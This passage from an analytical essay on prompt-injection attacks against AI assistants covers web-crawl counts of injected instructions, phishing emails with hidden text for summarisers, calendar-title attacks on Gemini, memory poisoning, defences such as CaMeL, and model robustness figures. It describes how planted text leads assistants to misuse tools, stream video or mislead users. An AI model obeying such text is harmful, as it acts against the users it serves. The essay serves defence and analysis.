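where A is the number of hostile messages or pages that the assistant reads for the user in a year, s is the share that succeed, and H is the average harm from a success. The Gemini study rates H in broad bands and shows that s was above zero. It does not estimate A, and it gives no success rate from which to calculate s.

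The missing numbers could change the ranking. A marketer can send spam to a million people and profit if a few respond. Streaming a stranger's kitchen over Zoom is far more intrusive, but fewer people have a reason to do it. The most common attack could therefore be one that the study rates as medium.

### Hostile text on the web

Prompt injection attempts are easiest to count on web pages because researchers can search them in bulk. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

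The researchers confirmed that 15,387 of the 31,206 matches, about half, were real, and found them on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl data, 9,676 pages contained at least one confirmed instance, or roughly one page in 124,000.

Few of them resemble the attacks on Gemini:

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Telling it to produce random numbers |
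| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Forbidding its use for training |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | Asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Replacing the task for no obvious reason |
| Promoting a site, product or person | 1,521 | Demanding a positive review |
| Stealing information | 13 | Asking for hidden secrets |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because an instance can have several purposes. Of the 13 attempts to steal information, nine were requests for the model to reveal its developer's instructions and four were requests for secrets. Another 157 instances, listed under disruption in the table, contained destructive commands, such as commands to delete database tables.

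Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the main conflict is between website owners and the programs that collect their content. Many of the instructions serve more to keep these programs away than to cause harm, and a person whose assistant reads one may only get a useless answer.

The researchers also tested how often models followed instructions in a web page, running 5,200 trials with 13 models. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which helps a model identify where a passage came from. These laboratory results don't measure how often assistants in real use follow such instructions.

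By a rough calculation from these figures, an assistant that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would come across a page with an injected instruction about once every three and a half years. At the 8% rate, it would obey one about every 42 years, and that instruction would most likely be harmless.

However, assistants do not choose pages at random, and the instructions are concentrated on a few sites, one of which had 2,180. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as code comments, so an assistant that passes only visible text to its model would never encounter them. An attacker who plants text in job advertisements or product listings can reach the assistants that read those pages, even if such instructions are very rare across the whole web.

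Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in April after examining Common Crawl. Google searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the results, and had people review them. It found pranks, requests to AI summarisers, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. It also found a small number of malicious instructions, including some to steal data and others to delete all the files on the user's computer. The attempts at theft were mostly crude, and Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work. Google did not find significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

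The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as assistants gain abilities and criminals use AI to cut costs. The forecast is reasonable, but a three-month rise is weak evidence for it.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems because both have the same gaps. Both searched Common Crawl for known phrases, so they would miss a false statement worded like ordinary information, the kind of text Hermes often saved to memory. Google notes that the archive leaves out most social media. It also contains no private email or calendar invitations, which the attacks on Gemini used.

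More openly criminal uses have since appeared on the web. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An attacker can profit directly by hijacking an agent that can spend money, but not by hijacking a chatbot that only summarises pages.

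### Hostile text in email

The clearest evidence that criminals are trying promptware on email assistants comes from October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign found by Barracuda, an email security company. The message looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters based on the sender's reputation.

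Each message targeted both the human recipient and an AI assistant. The recipient got a password-protected attachment, with the password in the text, that would lead to stolen login details or malware. Hidden instructions were meant to make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Someone who had ignored the email might then go back and open it.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text that told the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The attacker hoped that an employee would see the task in the summary and send money to the wrong account. This is the same general kind of context poisoning as the Gemini spam demonstration, and the assistant doesn't need a payment tool for it to work.

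These are attempts, and Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant obeyed the hidden text. Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that the instructions may not even reach the model. That depends on how the product extracts an email's text, and some products may strip out hidden passages first.

A second campaign in the same month used a similar method. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fraudulent invoices for around $88,000 that the security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails impersonated a cybersecurity company and included messages that seemed to come from the recipient's chief executive or co-founder. They offered a discount that was about to expire, and most went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. Invisible text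 in the emails contained instructions for AI agents that summarise mail or act on it.

In both campaigns, the email also contained an ordinary lure that could work without an assistant. Adding a hidden paragraph takes almost no effort, so a criminal may include one even if it rarely succeeds. The hidden text is therefore good evidence that criminals know about the technique, but not that it works. Barracuda and Sublime Security sell protection against malicious email, so they have a reason to publicise new threats, though the messages are still real.

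In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. Such tools could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. On the Gemini study's scale, a tool that anyone could use would raise the expertise score from 2 to 3 and the average from 2.5 to 2.67. The risk level would not change, because these attacks are already in the top band for likelihood, but more people could carry them out.

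Commercial use appeared earlier, in the links that Microsoft found trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories.

Successful attacks may be hard to count. If an employee pays a false invoice after reading an assistant's summary, the company will probably record an ordinary invoice fraud. To identify promptware as the cause, an investigator would need to find the hidden text in the original email and a record of what the assistant told the employee. Thefts through an assistant's tools are also hard to identify, because they can look like the user's own activity in the logs. The lack of confirmed victims in these reports is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

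## Defences and how well they have held

Developers can defend an assistant against promptware by making the model less likely to obey a stranger's text, or by limiting what the model can do if it obeys. Google has done some of both with Gemini, but SafeBreach still got past these defences within months.

### Making the model less likely to obey

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that checks an email or web page for signs of an attack before the assistant uses it. It can help against all five threat classes because each starts with hostile text entering a conversation. Checking everything the assistant reads takes some extra computing. Classifiers also raise false alarms, because harmless text, such as a newsletter article that quotes a prompt injection, can look like an attack.

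Classifiers also struggle with text that doesn't sound like an order, such as the false facts that Dash and colleagues planted in assistants' memories.

Nassi and colleagues suggest adding fixed rules that involve no machine learning. One would compare replies with a dictionary of offensive words, and another would look for the "@" sign that calls up one of Gemini's agents. Such rules need few resources, and tricks aimed at trained models work less well on them, but each catches only a narrow range of attacks. The dictionary might have stopped the abusive speech, but it would have let the Kickstarter advertisement through. The "@" rule would need refining, since every email address contains the sign. It would also have missed some of the researchers' own attacks, because the titles they printed for opening the browser and starting Zoom do not contain the sign.

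Marking outside text means putting labels around whatever the assistant fetches and telling the model to treat it as material to read. This takes very little effort and applies to every threat class. Its effectiveness varies by model, as Pulipaka and colleagues found when they used warnings and markers to protect memory. The calendar attacks imitated the markers that close a block of fetched data, so a product also has to strip out imitations or use markers that an outsider can't predict.

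Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks, by showing it many examples and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. This is attractive for a consumer product because the developer does most of the work and the user has no extra questions to answer. However, training does not guarantee resistance, and it can make the model ignore outside instructions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that outside text sometimes has to change what an agent does, as when the agent reads a tool's documentation to learn how to use it. The paper compares prompt injection to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches more code while it runs, which is useful when the code comes from the right place. A model that ignored every outside instruction would therefore be safer but much less capable.

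### Comparing the plan with and without the outside text

Nassi and colleagues propose another check, called A/B testing. The assistant works out what it would do when its context includes the outside content, then simulates the same session without that content. If the outcomes differ, it asks the user before acting.

In the window attack, the user asks about upcoming events and then says "thanks". The assistant plans to open the window if the event titles are in its context, but has no reason to do more than reply if they are removed. Comparing the two plans exposes the attack even if no classifier recognised the title as hostile, and even though the instruction was delayed until the user's second message.

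The check makes the model do much of its work twice, but false alarms are a bigger problem. A user might ask the assistant to accept whichever meeting time a colleague has proposed by email. Without the email, the assistant can't know the time, so the two plans will differ even though nothing is wrong. The check therefore interrupts tasks in which the assistant acts on what it has read. It can also raise false alarms because a language model's output can vary between two runs on the same text.

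A developer could cut the false alarms by comparing only which tools the assistant plans to use. The colleague's proposed time would then not set off an alarm. But if the user had asked the assistant to clear out old appointments, a hostile title could change which ones it deleted without changing the list of tools.

The comparison is least convincing against context poisoning, although the researchers propose it for that attack too. An answer about tomorrow's meetings should change when the assistant can see the calendar. The defence would still need a way to tell whether a changed answer was normal or an advertisement, which is close to what the classifier was already doing. Nassi and colleagues describe the method in a few sentences and report no test of it.

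### Limiting what the model can do

Other measures assume that some hostile text will get through. The researchers match five measures, including the fixed rules and the comparison, to the threat classes:

| Measure | Context poisoning | Memory poisoning | Tool misuse | Automatic agent invocation | Automatic app invocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for input and output | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
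| Comparison with and without outside text | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation or a block after outside text | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on chained calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation of agents | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Isolation, which keeps each agent's context private, causes users little inconvenience. On its own it would not stop the calendar attacks, because the hostile title is part of the output that the Calendar agent passes to the orchestrator.

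Limits on chained calls appear in every column. The researchers would allow only one agent per inference (one run of the model in answer to a message) and require the user's approval if an agent used a second tool in the same run. This would stop a crude attack in which reading the calendar leads straight to opening the window, but it would not have stopped the delayed version the researchers filmed. In that version, the Calendar agent ran after the user's question and the Home agent ran after the user said "thanks", so each run involved only one agent.

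The gap matters most for tool misuse, where limits on chained tool calls are the only defence listed. Screenshots of the deleted appointment suggest that Gemini deleted it after the user thanked it. The deletion may have been the only tool call in that turn, so a limit on chained calls might not have stopped it. A developer could instead count calls across the whole conversation, but the assistant would then also interrupt someone who checked the calendar and later asked it to adjust the lights.

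Nassi and colleagues call the third measure in the table control flow integrity. In conventional security, this means checking that a running program jumps only to places its programmers allowed. Here it means that once a tool has brought in outside data, the assistant either can't start other agents or change its saved information, or must ask the user first. This handles delayed attacks better than Gemini's earlier one-turn block, provided the restriction lasts as long as the outside text stays in the context. A restriction that long would interrupt much ordinary work.

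Least privilege means giving the assistant only the permissions it needs for the task. It can limit the damage from any class of attack that involves tools, memory or other apps, but not from a reply that insults or misleads the user. Someone has to decide in advance what each task needs, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* explains why that is harder for agents than for ordinary apps. Android checks permissions at a clear boundary, where an app asks the system for something protected, such as the camera. An agent often has no comparable boundary. A browser agent acts by clicking and typing, and clicking a button marked "Confirm" might post a comment or pay an invoice. It is hard to write a rule about clicks that distinguishes the two, and the rule may break when the website changes its layout.

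User confirmation moves the decision outside the model. It is simple to build and covers every class of attack in which the assistant takes an action, but it protects people only if they see what they are approving and still have the patience to read it. The researchers also recommend a countdown with a cancel button. They leave the countdown out of their estimate of remaining risk because it puts the burden on the user, but they include confirmation, which does the same.

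Notices and undo buttons work afterwards. They cost little and interrupt nobody, but they can't recall a video stream or a stolen email.

### CaMeL, a plan fixed in advance

Most of these measures can be added to an existing assistant, but CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") changes how the assistant works. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich (2025), describes CaMeL, which builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one with tools and one that reads untrusted text.

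Suppose a user asks the assistant to email Dana the agenda for tomorrow's budget meeting. A planning model sees this request but none of the user's mail or calendar. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
event   = find_event("budget meeting", day = "tomorrow")
agenda  = ask_reader("Extract the agenda", event.description)
address = find_contact("Dana").email
send_email(to = address, body = agenda)
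```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When a line requires reading outside text, the interpreter calls a second model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as the text of the agenda. The planning model doesn't see that value.

If the event description contains an order to open the window, the model that reads it may be misled and the agenda may come out as nonsense. But the program has no line that opens a window, and nothing in the description can add one. Parameterised queries protect databases in the same way.

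Fixing the plan does not protect the values that pass through it. If Dana's address had come from the event description, an attacker who wrote the description could have supplied a different address, and the program would have sent the agenda there without changing its steps. CaMeL therefore gives each value a label, called a capability, that records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. An email policy could require that the recipient already has permission to see the contents. If the check fails, the interpreter can block the call or ask the user.

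This defence would give considerable protection against the calendar attacks. A question about upcoming events needs a program that only reads them, and that program could not delete an appointment. A later "thanks" needs no tool, but protection there depends on the product keeping event titles away from the planning model in later turns. Otherwise, the delayed instruction could reach the model through the conversation history.

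Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and chat tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force (67% in an earlier version of the paper), compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a small loss for a defence that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. CaMeL also used slightly under three times as many tokens as ordinary tool use, which makes it slower and more expensive.

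CaMeL's "provable security" is limited. It enforces only the policies it has, which somebody must write and keep up to date. A policy that is too loose lets data out, while a strict one means the user must repeatedly approve actions. CaMeL also does not try to stop attacks that change only the words of an answer. A hostile email could still make the assistant summarise it falsely, so much of context poisoning remains. Information can also leak indirectly, for example if the number of web requests depends on a private value.

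The design handles some useful requests poorly. If a user says "do whatever Dana's email asks", the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email. The assistant must then refuse, ask the user to spell out the task, or let outside text influence the plan. AgentDojo gives a fair idea of how often this problem arises in the benchmark's own tasks, but real users may make open-ended requests more often.

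### The estimate of the remaining risk

Nassi and colleagues estimated how much safer Gemini would be with their five measures combined. They kept the impact ratings and scored the likelihood again on the same six factors:

| Factor | Before | After | Assumption about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 | Needs a cluster of graphics processors |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 | Has doctoral-level skills in AI |
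| Opportunity | 3 | 3 | Can attack at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | Knows in detail how the defences work |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 | Needs several months |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 | Relies on an everyday request |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 | |

The new average is 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17, which counts as "unlikely". On that basis, none of the 14 scenarios would remain above medium risk. Six would be medium, four low and four very low.

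The researchers estimated the new scores without building the combined defence or trying to break it. They assumed that an attacker would need an unusually encoded prompt, and that creating one would take rare skills, expensive hardware and months of work.

It is also close to a boundary, because an average of 1.2 or more counts as "moderately likely" and one extra point on any factor would change the label. Six scenarios, including the Zoom stream and the theft of emails, would then be high risks instead of medium ones. If the attacker needed only a laptop and everything else stayed the same, the average would be 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5.

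The score for knowledge may be too low, because it assumes that an attacker must learn how Google built its defences. Anyone can open a Gemini account and send themselves hostile invitations until one works. The researchers tested their attacks on their own accounts. An attacker could learn something about the defences from repeated failures, without any inside knowledge.

The scores are also based on the first attacker to find a way through. Others may be able to copy a successful prompt without graphics processors or months of preparation. For them, the average could return to 2.5 until Google blocks that prompt.

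The researchers gave all five classes the same score, even though their table lists five measures against automatic agent invocation and only one against tool misuse. Getting past a limit on chained calls would probably take less effort than getting past all the measures together. The estimate is reasonable as a target for good defences, but it is weak evidence that this set would meet it.

### Google's fixes and the notification attack

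Google received a detailed report of the attacks, with videos, on 22 February 2025. It met the researchers online on 6 March and asked for 90 days to develop and deploy its defences. On 26 June it asked them to include a statement in their paper.

Google may have called the attacks "theoretical" in that statement because nobody had found criminals using them. The word was still a poor choice, since one of the attacks had switched on a boiler.

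The same statement describes a high-priority effort and three kinds of defence:

- more user confirmations for sensitive actions
- stricter handling of web addresses, including rules based on how far Google trusts them
- classifiers that look for prompt injection

Google said it had validated these defences in "extensive internal testing" and deployed them to all users before the study came out. The statement included no test results.

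A Google blog post from the same month, which Nassi and colleagues summarise, lists two further defences. One is "security thought reinforcement", which reminds the model to keep to the user's task, and the other notifies users when Google has blocked something. Nassi and colleagues write that when they ran their attacks, the defences in the post either did not work or were not yet in place.

Google's defences overlap with the five measures in the estimate mainly in their use of confirmation. Google's statement includes neither the comparison with and without outside text nor a limit on chained calls. Google also filters web addresses to counter data theft through links, a measure that is not among the researchers' five.

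SafeBreach's attack through phone notifications defeated the confirmation check that Google had added. SafeBreach reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025, less than two months after the statement. Google confirmed a fix 89 days later, on 14 November, and SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026.

The results included several from the original study. The last column gives the risk that Nassi and colleagues expected to remain with all their measures in place:

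| Outcome | In the original study | Through notifications | Estimated remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Described as an extension of the spam attack | Listed among the results | Medium |
| False information in permanent memory | Cited from Rehberger's work | Achieved | Very low |
| Rough location through a web page | Achieved | Achieved | Low |
| Live video through Zoom | Achieved | Achieved | Medium |

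SafeBreach's results do not include the thefts of meeting titles and email subjects. Their absence fits with Google's stricter handling of web addresses and is the best sign that one of the fixes worked.

The estimate assumed that several layers of defence together would make a successful attack improbable, but Google's layers failed against a new way of delivering the text. The attack does not directly refute the estimate, because Google had deployed different defences from the ones the researchers scored. SafeBreach also had a head start because Or Yair, one of the study's authors, worked there, and a newcomer might have needed longer.

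Google's speed is harder to judge. It roughly kept to the 90 days it had requested for the first attack, and it fixed the second before anyone published it. But for nearly three months it knew of a working attack and its users did not, so they had no particular reason to stop asking Gemini to read out their messages.

### What current models resist

Model developers now publish measurements of prompt injection, which makes progress easier to see than it was in early 2025. Anthropic publishes the clearest series. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests of any model compared.

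Anthropic wrote that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports from the Opus 5 system card that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that in a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The article says the near-immunity applies to Anthropic's own software, so the browser result may depend partly on safeguards outside the model.

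In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, few attacks worked when typed directly into the chat, but more succeeded through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second result matters to anyone whose assistant reads email. GPT-5.6 is an older model, though, so the result doesn't settle how well GPT-6.2 Astra resists such attacks.

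Outside Google, Gray Swan tested an older Gemini model, 2.5 Pro, alongside 12 others in a three-week public contest. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, which included email assistants and smart-home controllers. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). These rates can't be assumed to hold for Gemini 4, whose training and safeguards may be quite different.

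The following figures come from several tests with different rules:

| Model | Test | Attempts counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
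| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, no added safeguards | Up to 100 per environment | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, improved safeguards | Up to 100 per environment | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's public contest | Each attempt separately | 0.5% |
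| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gray Swan's public contest | Each attempt separately | 8.5% |

The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card, are the clearest example of why a single number can mislead. The model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but was compromised in most cases when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker could try repeatedly. Added safeguards helped but did not make the graphical setting safe.

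The number of attempts can change a result more than the choice of model. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker who could try 200 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the same calculation predicts near-certain success after 200 tries, but the actual figure was 78.6%, presumably because some scenarios were much harder than others. Still, a one-attempt test understates the risk from an attacker who can email the same person every day.

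The tests also define success differently. In Gray Swan's contest, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user, so an attack that opened a window and announced it would have counted as a failure. This partly explains why the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.5% there and 8.0% in Anthropic's browser test, where an automated attacker adjusted its prompts during the test. Anthropic used the same attacker for the 8.0% and 1.4% figures, so they can be compared. They show that safeguards around a model can matter more than the model alone, although the company's older safeguards had reduced the rate only to 7.6%.

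Studies of adaptive attackers, who redesign their prompts to get past a particular defence, suggest that tests with fixed attacks often understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

In August 2025 Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the kill-chain papers, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2025): "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Later figures are more encouraging, since far more attacks now fail in the same kinds of test, but his judgement still holds if "secure" means that a stranger's text can never take control. According to The Decoder, OpenAI accepted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts may be good enough to summarise mail but not to control the locks on a house.

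### What a user can do

Nassi and colleagues advise users to disconnect every service they don't need, but they don't want safety to depend on users doing so. Most people are not security experts and may not understand what they have allowed. The advice is still worth following, because disconnecting a service protects it even when every filter fails.

It makes sense to first disconnect the services that could do the most harm and that the user would miss least. Someone who never controls the heating through Gemini can disconnect Google Home. On an Android phone, disconnecting the Utilities agent removes the route that the 2025 attacks used to open Zoom and the browser. Appointments remain exposed while the calendar is connected, so someone who only wants to know when the next meeting starts may be better off checking the calendar directly.

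The safest setting in Google Calendar keeps every invitation, even one from a known sender, off the calendar until the user responds. The invitation text still reaches the inbox, so it can be risky to ask an assistant to go through mail from strangers and act on it in the same conversation. Starting a new conversation after reading such mail removes a planted instruction that would be triggered when the user says "thanks". If the instruction is in an event title, the user also has to delete the event, or the assistant may fetch it again.

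Confirmation requests are worth reading carefully, especially when the user's last message didn't ask for anything. If Gemini asks to open a link after the user says "great", the safest answer is no. Reading message notifications on the screen instead of having Gemini read them aloud avoids the route SafeBreach used.

Users should also review the assistant's saved information from time to time. An unfamiliar preference for a company or product is worth removing even if it looks harmless, since the user can add it again.
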